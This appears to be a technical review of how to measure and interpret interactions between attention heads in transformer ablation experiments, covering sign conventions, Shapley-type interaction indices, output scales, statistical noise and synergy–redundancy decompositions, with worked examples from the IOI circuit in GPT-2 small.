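Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it and again before computing the logits. This rescaling can make heads interact even when they share no task. Suppose normalization divides the stream by its length, and the stream starts as a vector of length 3 that is irrelevant to the answer. Head 1 adds 4 units in the direction of the answer, and head 2 adds 12 units in a third direction. All three directions are perpendicular.

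With head 1 alone, the length is 5 and the answer component is 4/5. With both heads, the length is 13 and the answer component is 4/13. Without head 1, the answer component is 0. The discrete derivative is 4/13 − 4/5 − 0 + 0 ≈ −0.49, even though head 2 writes nothing about the answer. If we freeze the scale at its value in the intact model, head 1 gives an answer component of 4/13 with or without head 2, and the interaction disappears. A single head in a real model usually changes the length far less, but repeating a measurement with frozen scales is a useful check.

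Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a more general result for a component and everything that bypasses it. When the downstream computation is smooth, the interaction between the component and the bypass is the product of how far the change of input moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and the average curvature of the downstream computation. The interaction is zero if that computation is linear plus a constant over the relevant range.

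Replacing activations with ones from a very similar prompt therefore tends to produce small interactions. On the IOI task, noising and denoising ranked the heads similarly when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names (rank correlation 0.92), but the correlation fell to 0.51 when the corrupted prompt contained no repeated name.

The same paper tested 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, which researchers use as benchmarks because their mechanisms are known. In 99 of them, it found essentially no interaction between any component and its bypass. The compiled transformers store each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so they are a poor test of whether an interaction index works on trained models.

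### One prompt or average behaviour

A game can describe the model's behaviour on one prompt or its average behaviour over many. Discrete derivatives are linear in v, so averaging them over prompts gives the same result as computing them from averaged measurements. Averaging their magnitudes instead gives a larger score when the sign of a pair's interaction varies between prompts.

Averages can also hide a component's specialised role. Held and Yang measured accuracy on 512 examples in each of 15 languages. One head in layer six had a positive Shapley value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages, so an average over all 15 would make the head look simply harmful.

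Head scores also depend on whether the prompt asks for a direct answer or for reasoning first. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* compared the two kinds of prompt in Qwen and found that their head scores had a correlation of only 0.29 to 0.49, although this estimate rests on nine examples of reasoning.

### Four forward passes for one pair

The smallest useful experiment on heads i and j needs four forward passes per prompt:

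1. Run the intact model and record v(N).
2. Ablate head i and record v(N∖{i}).
3. Ablate head j and record v(N∖{j}).
4. Ablate both and record v(N∖{i, j}).

Adding the first and last values and subtracting the other two gives the discrete derivative. Resample ablation also requires a run on the donor prompt to collect the replacement outputs. The researcher repeats this over many prompts and calculates the mean and its uncertainty from the per-prompt derivatives.

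For example, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating negative name mover 10.7 raised the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 once S-inhibition head 8.6 was removed. The marginal contribution of 10.7 is therefore −1.25 with 8.6 and −0.62 without it, so the derivative is −0.63.

Such a number is hard to interpret or reproduce without the following details.

| Choice | What to report |
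|---|---|
| Unit | Query head, key-value head, neuron, feature or edge, and the token positions affected |
| Replacement | Zero, mean or another input's activation, and whether both heads use the same donor |
| Context | Which other components are ablated, and which always stay in place |
| Later components | Whether they recompute or stay frozen, and whether normalization scales are frozen |
| Measurement | The metric and its sign convention |
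| Prompts | Their number, templates and style, and how the scores are averaged |
| Results | All four values with their uncertainty |

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* specifies several of these for its IOI experiment, which uses ten heads, mean ablation, and an average over prompts with the names in either order. Its value function v is the negative logit difference. Negating v reverses the sign of every discrete derivative, so a reader who missed the negation could confuse synergy with redundancy.

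Publishing all four values is also safer than publishing a ratio. The largest ratio in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, +0.678, comes from dividing an interaction of 0.122 by an expected effect of 0.180. The much larger interaction in AlphaMed-8B has a ratio of only −0.237.

Unreported choices have already led to conflicting input attributions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to differences in the value function, the reference input and similar choices, and propose a ten-item reporting checklist.

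### Recovering direction

The discrete derivative is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two heads acts on the other. In the A–B chain, A influences B, and the reverse is impossible.

The Metagame paper by Baniecki and colleagues defines directed scores, so the influence of player j on player i can differ from that of i on j. The scores can be built from any attribution method that scores individual players and can be rerun with some players masked. Player i is kept present, and its attribution becomes the value function of a new game among the other players. The Shapley value of j in this game is the directed score j → i. The individual effect of i is its attribution when all other players are masked. This effect and all the directed scores pointing to i sum to i's original attribution.

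Their example is f = x₁ + x₁x₂², with zero as the baseline. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the individual effects are 1 and 0, and the directed scores depend on the attribution method:

| Attribution method | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 |

Integrated Hessians separate these effects less cleanly, giving feature 2 an individual effect of 4/9 even though it has no effect without feature 1. An earlier directed index by Masoomi and colleagues has a different fault because its score for 1 → 2 includes half of feature 1's own effect.

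With Shapley values as the starting point, the scores in the two directions are always equal. A group U of u players gives player i a share m(U)/u, and the new game divides that share equally among the other u − 1 members. Each group containing the pair therefore adds m(U)/[u(u − 1)] to the score in each direction. Summed over these groups, each direction's score is half of the pair's Shapley–Taylor score at k = 2.

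Any asymmetry has to come from the attribution method and need not reflect which player acts first. In the example, it arises because x₂ is squared. Replacing x₂² with x₂ leaves all four on/off values unchanged, but integrated gradients then give 1/2 in each direction.

The paper applies the scores to text tokens, image patches and concepts in image generation, but not to attention heads. On images made of four pictures, directed scores based on CLIP's attention placed 90% of the interaction strength on the correct word-picture pairs, compared with 25% for the attention scores alone. This is strong evidence that the method finds the right pairs, but the test does not check whether the direction is right.

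Within a forward pass, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, which settles part of the question for heads. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses this order to score how strongly one component affects what a later one selects, and compares its scores with the effects of 156 knockouts in Pythia-6.9B. For a single pair, a fifth forward pass is enough, in which the researcher ablates the earlier head while holding the later one at its intact output. If most of the damage disappears, the earlier head's effect passed mostly through the later one.

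## Reading the sign and size of a score

Researchers usually read the sign of a pair's score as synergy or redundancy. The most common error is to do this without checking whether the score is calculated from the performance of the kept components or from the damage caused by ablation. The two calculations give opposite signs for every pair.

### Kept components and ablation damage

Let D(R) = v(N) − v(N∖R) be the damage from removing the players in R from the intact model. The damage interaction of a group T with t players is the usual alternating sum, applied to damages:

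Σ (−1)^(t − |R|) · D(R), over all R ⊆ T

The signs sum to zero, so the constant v(N) cancels and only −v(N∖R) remains in each term. Now describe each term by the members of T that stay in place, L = T∖R. Since |R| = t − |L|, the sign (−1)^(t − |R|) equals (−1)^|L|, which is (−1)ᵗ · (−1)^(t − |L|). The sum is therefore

damage interaction of T = (−1)^(t + 1) · Δ_T(N∖T)

where Δ_T(N∖T) is the discrete derivative of v with all other players present. The two quantities are equal for single players, opposite for pairs and equal again for triples. The two-head gates confirm the rule for pairs:

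| | Damage without head 1 | Damage without head 2 | Damage without both | Damage interaction | Derivative of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 | −1 |

If a pair's joint damage is less than the sum of its two individual damages, the pair is therefore on the AND side, although some studies, including *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), label such pairs redundant.

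Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their score for a head and everything that bypasses it follows the kept convention. Name mover 9.9 contributes 2.58 to the logit difference when the rest of the model runs on a corrupted prompt, but only 0.29 in the intact model, so it scores −2.28. Their score for two groups of heads follows the damage convention, and backup head 10.2 and the name movers together score +0.26. Despite the opposite signs, both results mean that a head matters less when other parts of the model are working.

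The rule also holds for indices that treat large and small contexts alike. *Bi-capacities Part II* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2007) states it for the Shapley interaction index, calling the damage game the conjugate. The Banzhaf index follows it too, but Shapley–Taylor scores also change in magnitude. *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube* (2009) proves a similar rule for continuous inputs and notes that if a game is identical to its own damage game, every even-order score is zero, because it must equal its own negative. The three-player majority game has this property, so its pairs score zero under both the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices.

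Some published scores differ by more than their sign. In the three-head OR game, a pair has a dividend of −1 but a damage interaction of 0, because the dividend is computed from the empty context and the damage interaction from the intact model.

Defining v as a loss reverses the sign of a score at every order. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* negates the logit difference, which has the same effect. Switching to damage reverses the sign only at even orders. The table shows the effect on gates whose members are the only players.

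| Measurement | AND pair | OR pair | AND triple | OR triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with players kept | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ablation damage | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Loss with players kept | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

### What a negative pair score can mean

Even when the sign convention is fixed, a negative score on kept components has at least five possible causes. The score is only the difference between a head's contributions with and without its partner, so the two separate contributions are more informative than the score.

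| Cause | v(∅), v({1}), v({2}), v({1,2}) | Score | Head 2's contribution without head 1, then with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | +1, 0 |
| Saturation | 0.50, 0.88, 0.88, 0.98 | −0.28 | +0.38, +0.10 |
| Interference | 0, 0.80, 0, 0.31 | −0.49 | 0, −0.49 |
| Suppression | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0, −1 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −2 | +1, −1 |

XOR is the easiest to recognise because each head improves performance on its own, but the two together harm it. Removing either head from the intact model improves performance, which never happens with redundant heads.

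Redundancy and saturation can both produce a negative score. In the saturation row, two heads add to the same logit difference and the probability gets close to its maximum, so measuring in logits removes the interaction. If the saturation happens inside the network, one can instead halve the outputs of both heads and recompute the score. If the heads are redundant because the model uses only the stronger of two signals, the score halves too. In the saturation example it shrinks by more than half, from −0.28 to −0.08, because weaker signals saturate less.

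Redundant heads may also change their outputs when one of them is removed. To test for this, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers of the IOI circuit and fixed the eight backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so part of the compensation comes from changes in the backups' outputs. Such compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups replaced about 70% of a lost component's effect. If a head contributes 1 and its backup contributes 0.7 only when that head is missing, the score is 1 − 1 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.7.

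In both interference and suppression, a head does nothing by itself but reduces what its partner achieves. The interference row is the earlier normalization example, in which freezing the scales removes the interaction. A suppressing head reads its partner's signal and writes against it. Path patching can test for suppression by changing only what one component receives from another. If head 2 stops doing harm once it no longer receives head 1's signal, suppression is the better explanation.

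The IOI circuit contains several of these relationships. The contributions below come from Vaidyanathan and colleagues and are in logit-difference units, with signs converted to the kept convention.

| Head | Partner | Contribution with partner | Contribution without partner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup 10.2 | Name movers | +0.05 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| Backup 11.2 | Name movers | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.60 |
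| Negative name mover 10.7 | Name movers | −1.25 | +0.27 | −1.52 |
| Negative name mover 11.10 | S-inhibition head 8.6 | −0.83 | −0.41 | −0.42 |

Only the first row fits the usual idea of redundancy. Heads 11.2 and 10.7 switch from harming the task to helping it when the name movers are removed, and about half of the harm from head 11.10 occurs only when head 8.6 is present. The head with the largest negative score in the table makes the intact model worse.

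A head's score against the whole rest of the model is even harder to interpret. Backup heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have negative scores, from −0.10 to −0.37, but their interactions with the name movers are at most 0.02 in magnitude, so the negative scores don't show that these heads stand in for the name movers. Induction head 5.5 and negative name mover 10.7 both have positive scores against the rest of the model, but their scores with S-inhibition head 8.6 are +0.50 and −0.63, respectively.

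### Why triples need a different reading

A triple's score is the pair score with the third head present minus the pair score with it absent, by the recursive property of discrete derivatives. It therefore measures how much the third head changes the interaction between the other two, and the same triple score can occur with different pair scores in the third head's absence.

| Game | Pair {1,2} without head 3 | Pair {1,2} with head 3 | Triple |
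|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| OR | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Majority | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Head 3 with head 1 or head 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Adding head 3 creates a synergy in the AND game and removes a redundancy in the OR game. Both changes are +1, so a positive triple score does not identify the kind of gate. A negative score is also ambiguous because it can mean that a synergy became a redundancy or that a redundancy appeared where there was no interaction.

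Reporting the pair score in both states of the third head remedies this. It takes no extra runs, because the eight runs for the triple already include the four needed for each state.

### How the output scale creates interactions

Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, whatever the other does. They have no interaction in logits. Converting the logit difference to a probability or a log-probability gives these scores:

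| Logit difference with neither head | Logits | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

When the logit starts at 0, the heads look redundant on the probability scale, as in the saturation row above. When it starts at −4, the same heads look synergistic, because the probability is 0.02 with neither head, 0.12 with either head alone and 0.50 with both. The probability curve bends upwards below one half and downwards above it, so the sign of the score depends on how easy the prompt is. The log-probability curve bends downwards everywhere, so additive heads look redundant on every prompt.

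Accuracy is a worse metric because it depends only on whether the logit difference is positive. If the logit difference starts at −1, either head alone makes it positive, so the pair forms an OR gate. If it starts at −3, the model needs both heads, so they form an AND gate.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the ablated model's output distribution has moved from the original. It has a related problem because it grows roughly with the square of a small change in logits. For the same two heads, starting from 0, removing either one gives a KL divergence of 0.07, and removing both gives 0.60, more than four times the sum. Two purely additive heads therefore look like strong backups for each other. If they pushed the logits in opposite directions, their joint KL would be smaller than the sum. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in a language model, compares joint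 and summed KL for pairs of heads, so its additivity results partly reflect whether two heads push the output in the same direction.

Gong and colleagues also use a squared measure of the change in output, but they apply it to one head at a time, before and after removing a set of other heads. If the heads are additive, removing the others doesn't change that head's effect on the logits, so the difference between the two squared values is zero and there is no spurious score.

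### Which scale is warranted?

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits because components' contributions add up in logits. A head can easily add 1 to a logit difference but cannot easily multiply it by 1.5. They acknowledge exceptions, such as heads whose output depends on the current logit difference. Logits are still the best default for studying how components work together. Probability is appropriate for measuring how often the model will produce an answer, but part of the measured interaction then comes from converting logits to probabilities.

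Some interactions do not depend on the choice of scale. An increasing rescaling of v can remove a pair's interaction if and only if each head's effect has the same sign (positive, negative or zero) whether or not the other head is present. For example, two heads that independently succeed half the time give v = 0 with neither head, 1/2 with either one alone and 3/4 with both, for a score of −1/4. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of the failure rate turns these values into 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is the SUM game, so the same heads can be described as partly redundant or as independent, depending on the scale.

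An increasing rescaling cannot remove the interaction in a pure AND, OR or XOR gate. It also cannot remove the interaction in the average results for the IOI circuit and the remaining heads of GPT-2 small, because those heads help when the circuit is intact and harm when it is ablated. This kind of sign reversal is stronger evidence of a real dependence than a large score in which both contributions are positive.

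### Negative interactions and Shapley values

Negative interactions also affect the scores of single components. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, write the Shapley value as a player's effect on the empty coalition plus a weighted sum of its pair interactions:

φ(i) = v({i}) − v(∅) + Σ Δᵢⱼ(S) / [n · C(n − 1, s)]

The sum runs over every partner j and every context S without i or j, where s is the size of S. This sum equals half the sum of the player's Shapley–Taylor pair scores at k = 2. Every negative derivative lowers the value. Chang and colleagues also prove that a game has no negative pair derivatives exactly when it is convex, meaning that a player's contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. They argue that requiring scores to add up to the output is reasonable in convex games but undervalues important players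 in other games.

Their first example has eight on/off inputs:

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

Input 8 can produce 7 by itself and input 4 can produce only 4, yet input 8 has the lower Shapley value (2.5 versus 3.25) because it shares most of its credit with three close substitutes. A second example involves saturation. In 10σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄), where σ is the curve that converts logits to probabilities, input 1 has a lower Shapley value than input 3 (2.51 versus 3.73) because input 2 alone already brings the first term close to its ceiling.

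These results follow from what the Shapley value measures, though Chang and colleagues consider them counterintuitive. Removing input 8 from the full set lowers f by 1, while removing input 4 lowers it by 3. Whether input 8 deserves more credit depends on whether we care about its effect alone or the effect of removing it from the full set.

Their alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), replaces every negative derivative in the formula with zero. It gives inputs 8 and 4 scores of 7 and 4. It agrees with the Shapley value in convex games and gives up efficiency in the rest. The eight scores in the first example add up to 32, although f is only 11 with all inputs present. The two-head games show what else changes:

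| Game | Shapley values of heads 1 and 2 | API scores of heads 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| OR | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| Suppression | 1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0 |
| XOR | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

API separates AND from OR, which the Shapley value cannot do. However, it gives a suppressing head the same score as an idle one, and it gives full credit to two XOR heads that together ruin the output. Chang and colleagues warn that dropping all negative interactions can misrepresent some variables when a fall in the output is meaningful. Such a fall is usually meaningful in a circuit with negative name movers.

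Chang and colleagues tested API on input features only. They divided each image into 400 patches and inserted them into a blank image in order of score. API needed 203 patches on average to bring an image classifier's output very close to the original, compared with 282 for sampled Shapley values and 272 for KernelSHAP, a regression estimate of the same values. This test favours API because it starts from a blank image, where the most useful patches are those that are effective with few others present. KernelSHAP sometimes did better on a second test, which measured the classifier's output after adding the top patches or removing the bottom ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that their gradient approximation of the interactions may be responsible.

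For a movie review, the sampled Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", while API highlighted "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". The longer highlight is a more readable explanation and suits a case where several words express the same judgement. For attention heads, reporting the positive and negative parts of the sum separately would keep this benefit without hiding suppression.

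### Comparing sizes across models and tasks

A score of −0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model's output can vary. *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube* notes that linear interaction indices only allow comparisons within one function, because doubling the output doubles every score. It proposes a correlation coefficient instead. For a pair of heads, the equivalent is the correlation between v and the product of the two heads' settings (+1 for kept, −1 for ablated), with all coalitions weighted equally.

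This correlation is +0.58 for the AND gate, −0.58 for OR, −1 for XOR and 0 for SUM. Its square is the pair's Sobol index, so the correlation gives the same information about size and also shows the sign. It is about +0.34 for the IOI circuit and the remaining heads.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* instead uses the ratio described earlier, which is unstable for redundant heads. The paper finds no rule that predicts the sign of the interaction, but it covers only three pairs, each an attention head and an MLP, which is too few to show that no rule exists.

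### Noise in a four-term difference

If measurement errors are independent with variance σ², a pair's score, like any second-order dividend, has variance 4σ², while the damage from a single ablation has variance 2σ². Interactions also tend to be smaller than damages. Measuring an interaction half the size of a damage takes eight times as many prompts as measuring the damage with the same relative precision.

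Using the same prompts in all four runs reduces the noise. If any two of the four measurements have correlation ρ across prompts, the variance becomes

4σ²(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, the variance of the interaction is a tenth of its value for independent runs, because whatever makes a prompt easy or hard in all four runs cancels. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results for the IOI circuit and the remaining heads, the three damages have 95% confidence intervals of ±0.14, ±0.08 and ±0.15. If the damages were independent, their interaction would have an interval of ±0.22, but the interval from per-prompt scores is ±0.08. Independent samples would need about seven times as many prompts to reach the same precision.

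With enough prompts, even negligible interactions become statistically significant. The weakest of the 36 pairs between S-inhibition heads and their upstream heads has an interaction of magnitude 0.004, compared with an average logit difference of about 3.6 on the task, yet its confidence interval excludes zero.

A clear average can also hide disagreement between prompts. Name mover 10.0 has an average score of −0.44 against the rest of the model, with an interval of ±0.04 from 1,000 prompt pairs. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.60 across prompts, so the score is probably positive on a fair number of them. A pair that scored +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half would average zero. Plotting the per-prompt scores, or averaging separately for each sentence template, would show such disagreement.

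Averaging absolute values overstates interaction when the measurements are noisy. With normally distributed noise and no interaction, the average absolute score is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. API has a similar bias, because it sets negative values to zero and keeps only the upward errors. Zero and mean ablation always give the same result on a given prompt, so differences between prompts are not measurement noise. With resample ablation, some of the variation comes from the choice of donor, which can be measured by repeating each prompt with several donors.

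### Comparison with random components

Almost every pair of components in a nonlinear network interacts a little. It is therefore more useful to compare a pair's score with the scores of other pairs with no known relationship than to use a confidence interval to test whether the score differs from zero.

Comparison components should resemble the ones under study. Larger disturbances tend to produce larger interactions, so two important heads will usually stand out against random pairs even if they are unrelated. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, displacement of the output and depth. They then ranked the other heads by how much their effects grew after each set was removed. With the name movers removed, a known backup outranked another head about 94% of the time, where 50% is chance. With the matched sets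 removed, the figure was 40%, with a spread of 13 points, so damage alone does not make the backups stand out. However, 16 comparison sets cannot give an empirical p-value below 1/17, or about 6%, so a claim about a weaker effect would need more sets.

Testing many pairs also produces false positives. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* scores single MLP neurons and selects those at least two standard deviations above the average for random neurons. About 2.3% of unrelated neurons should pass this threshold by chance. With roughly 450 to 510 candidates per model, the paper estimates that up to 18% to 27% of the selected neurons could be false discoveries. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so about 237 unrelated pairs would pass the same threshold. Researchers can limit false positives by choosing pairs on one set of prompts and testing them on another.

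### Dependence on the ablation

The size of a score also depends on how far the ablation moves each component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually shifted the activations of six IOI heads from their normal values towards their values on a corrupted prompt, and each head's interaction with the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the shift. Scores from a mild ablation and a drastic one are therefore not comparable, even for the same head.

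The same paper compares mean and resample ablation on a task where GPT-2 small completes the end year of an event, which must be later than the start year. The damage interactions of the first four MLPs, numbered from 0, had the same sign under both methods for all six pairs. The sizes agreed closely for some pairs and less well for others:

| Pair | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
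| MLPs 0 and 1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLPs 1 and 2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLPs 2 and 3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |
| MLPs 1 and 3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |

This agreement makes the signs more credible, but it is a fairly weak test because both methods used the same corrupted prompts. Changing the prompts can matter more than changing the method. A score near zero may only mean that the corruption did not affect the relevant mechanism.

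## When one number mixes synergy and redundancy

In the three-head majority game, heads 1 and 2 form an AND gate when head 3 is absent and an OR gate when head 3 is present. The two effects cancel, so the pair's Shapley and Banzhaf interaction scores are both 0, the same as for two heads that never affect each other.

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar and colleagues argue that a signed pair score cannot represent unique, redundant and synergistic contributions at once. A player's unique contribution is what it adds whatever else is present, its redundant contribution is what other players could supply in its place, and its synergistic contribution is what it adds only in combination. These categories come from partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010 to split the information that several sources carry about a target. According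 to *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), they did so partly because the sign of older measures was ambiguous. Synergy and redundancy are expected to occur together often, for example among genes that regulate the same process, according to *Signed and Unsigned Partial Information Decompositions of Continuous Network Interactions* (2021).

### The three-way XOR theorem

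Aghilar and colleagues prove their claim for three-way XOR, with random bits replacing the masked ones. Above order zero, only the triple has a nonzero dividend, which is +1/2 when the correct output is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. According to the theorem, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of 0, which misses the interaction, and the Shapley interaction index gives every pair ±1/4, which makes the three-way interaction look pairwise.

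The value of ±1/4 is correct, since a pair gets half of the triple's dividend. The zeros, however, depend on the maximum order. For an input whose correct output is 1, the formulas give:

| Pair score | Maximum order 2 | Maximum order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| n-Shapley | 1/4 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/6 | 0 |

The proof assumes that a Shapley–Taylor or Faith-Shap pair score depends only on the pair's own dividend. This is false when pairs are the largest groups scored, because their scores then include a share of the triple's dividend. If the index also scores triples, the pairs get 0 and the triple gets 1/2, which describes the game exactly. The theorem therefore shows that pair scores alone cannot identify a three-way interaction. Aghilar and colleagues limit the theorem to cases like this one, where all the dividends are of order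 three or higher.

Their experiment with trained networks also overstates the problem. They divide the sum of their own scores for unique, redundant and synergistic effects by the pair index, and report a ratio of 411 for the Shapley interaction index. In the exact game, this ratio is only (0 + 0 + 1/2) / (1/4) = 2. The gap probably arises because they computed the pair indices from the network's predictions but their own scores from its loss. When computed from predictions, the pair index is +1/4 for half of the inputs and −1/4 for the other half, so it averages to about zero. When computed from the loss, with a lower loss counted as better, it would be +1/4 for every input.

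### Minimum, maximum and empty-context gains

The alternative that Aghilar and colleagues propose looks at a player's marginal contribution, or gain, in every context. Let π be the gain in the empty context. Then

U = smallest gain

R = π − U

S = largest gain − π

The three scores add up to the largest gain. In the three-way XOR, an input reduces the expected squared error by 1/2 when both other inputs are present and by 0 otherwise, so U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2.

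Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2024) introduced the decomposition, which they call Hi-Fi, in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*. They fit a new regression for each set of inputs, so their scores describe what a model could learn from the data. In one of their examples, telling protons from pions in simulated detector data, a particle's momentum is redundant with its scattering angle but synergistic with its velocity, because momentum and velocity together determine its mass. Aghilar and colleagues mask inputs without retraining, so their scores describe what an existing model does, which is also what matters in ablation experiments.

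For a pair, they define S as the largest positive discrete derivative in any context and R as the size of the most negative one. If a pair has no derivative of the relevant sign, that score is zero. The three-head games show how the scores for heads and pairs differ:

| Game | U, R, S of each head | S, R of heads 1 and 2 as a pair | Shapley interaction of heads 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | +1/2 |
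| OR | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1/2 |
| Majority | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Head 3 with head 1 or head 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −1/2 |

The pair scores solve the problem of the majority game by reporting both a synergy and a redundancy, but the single-head scores don't solve it, because they are the same in three quite different games. In the last game, heads 1 and 2 are perfect substitutes, yet each has R = 0. This is because a head's R measures how far its gain falls below π, and neither head contributes anything in the empty context.

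Extremes also don't measure how common an effect is. If a pair is synergistic in 255 contexts and strongly redundant in one, that one context determines R.

Noise pushes the extremes further apart. With ten players, each player has 512 contexts. Suppose a player's true gain is the same in all of them and each measured gain has an independent, normally distributed error. The smallest measured gain will be about three standard deviations too low and the largest about three too high, so R and S will each be about three standard deviations even though the player has no interactions. Repeating the experiment and averaging the results doesn't remove this bias, because it has the same direction every time. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues guard against it by adding a variable to the context only if its effect exceeds what a randomly shuffled copy would produce.

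Searching only some of the contexts has the opposite effect, because the search can miss the true extremes. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) gives the example of searching a three-way XOR by adding one partner at a time. No single partner changes the first input's contribution, so the search stops immediately and reports no synergy, while an exhaustive search finds one bit.

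### Two players still give one net number

Van Santen and colleagues also show that the decomposition does not separate synergy from redundancy when a player has only one possible partner. R and S are then the negative and positive parts of one signed number, so at least one of them must be zero.

Suppose two sources each hold two bits, where the first bit is the same in both sources and the second bits are independent. The target consists of the shared bit and the XOR of the second bits. Each source alone provides one bit about the target and both together provide two, so the net interaction is zero and a method based on it reports R = S = 0. But the sources are redundant for the shared bit and synergistic for the XOR. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) tests four measures on a case where synergy and redundancy coexist. The measure that fails subtracts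 the sum of the parts from the whole, as a discrete derivative does.

In ablation terms, this is the SUM game, with values 0, 1, 1 and 2. Two independent sources that each provide one bit have the same values, so no score computed from these four numbers can distinguish the two cases, however many parts the score has. This limit is more basic than the theorem's because it comes from the measurements rather than from the choice of index.

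Separating the cases requires either a convention or more information about how the sources and the target are related. For an AND gate with random inputs, established measures give a redundancy of 0, 0.082 or 0.311 bits, but under all of them synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits. Van Santen and colleagues prove that Hi-Fi gives the lowest redundancy and synergy of any decomposition without negative parts. This result doesn't extend to ablation, where a component's gain can be negative.

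They also warn that with several partners, a player's R and S usually come from different contexts, so the two scores are not shares of a single total.

### Ten heads of the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues applied their method to ten heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They measured all 1,024 coalitions on 30 prompts, repeated this with five random selections of prompts, and averaged the results. The whole experiment took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

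The labels "synergy" and "redundancy" depend on whether a coalition contains the heads that are kept or the heads that are removed. The paper's appendix defines it as the kept heads. Negating the logit difference reverses the signs, but the pair formula reverses them back, so a positive derivative means synergy in the performance of the kept heads.

| Roles of the two heads | Number of pairs | Mean S | Mean R |
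|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Both name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Induction and name mover | 3 | 0.201 | 0.203 |
| Both S-inhibition | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Most of these results fit the known circuit. Induction heads feed S-inhibition heads in series, which should produce synergy, and work in parallel with duplicate-token heads, which should produce redundancy. The induction and name-mover pairs are the best evidence for the conflation argument, because their mean synergy and redundancy are nearly equal, so a net score would be close to zero. However, these are averages over three pairs, so they don't show whether both effects occur in the same pair.

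The paper's summary of these results is less reliable than the table. It describes pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but both same-role rows in the table have more synergy than redundancy. It also names induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with S − R = 0.193. That pair cannot be the most synergistic if the four pairs of its type average 0.380.

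The scores for single heads are easier to interpret next to the gains behind them:

| Head | Role | Smallest gain (U) | Gain in empty context (π) | Largest gain | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
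| 5.5 | Induction | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 | 0.148 | 1.139 |

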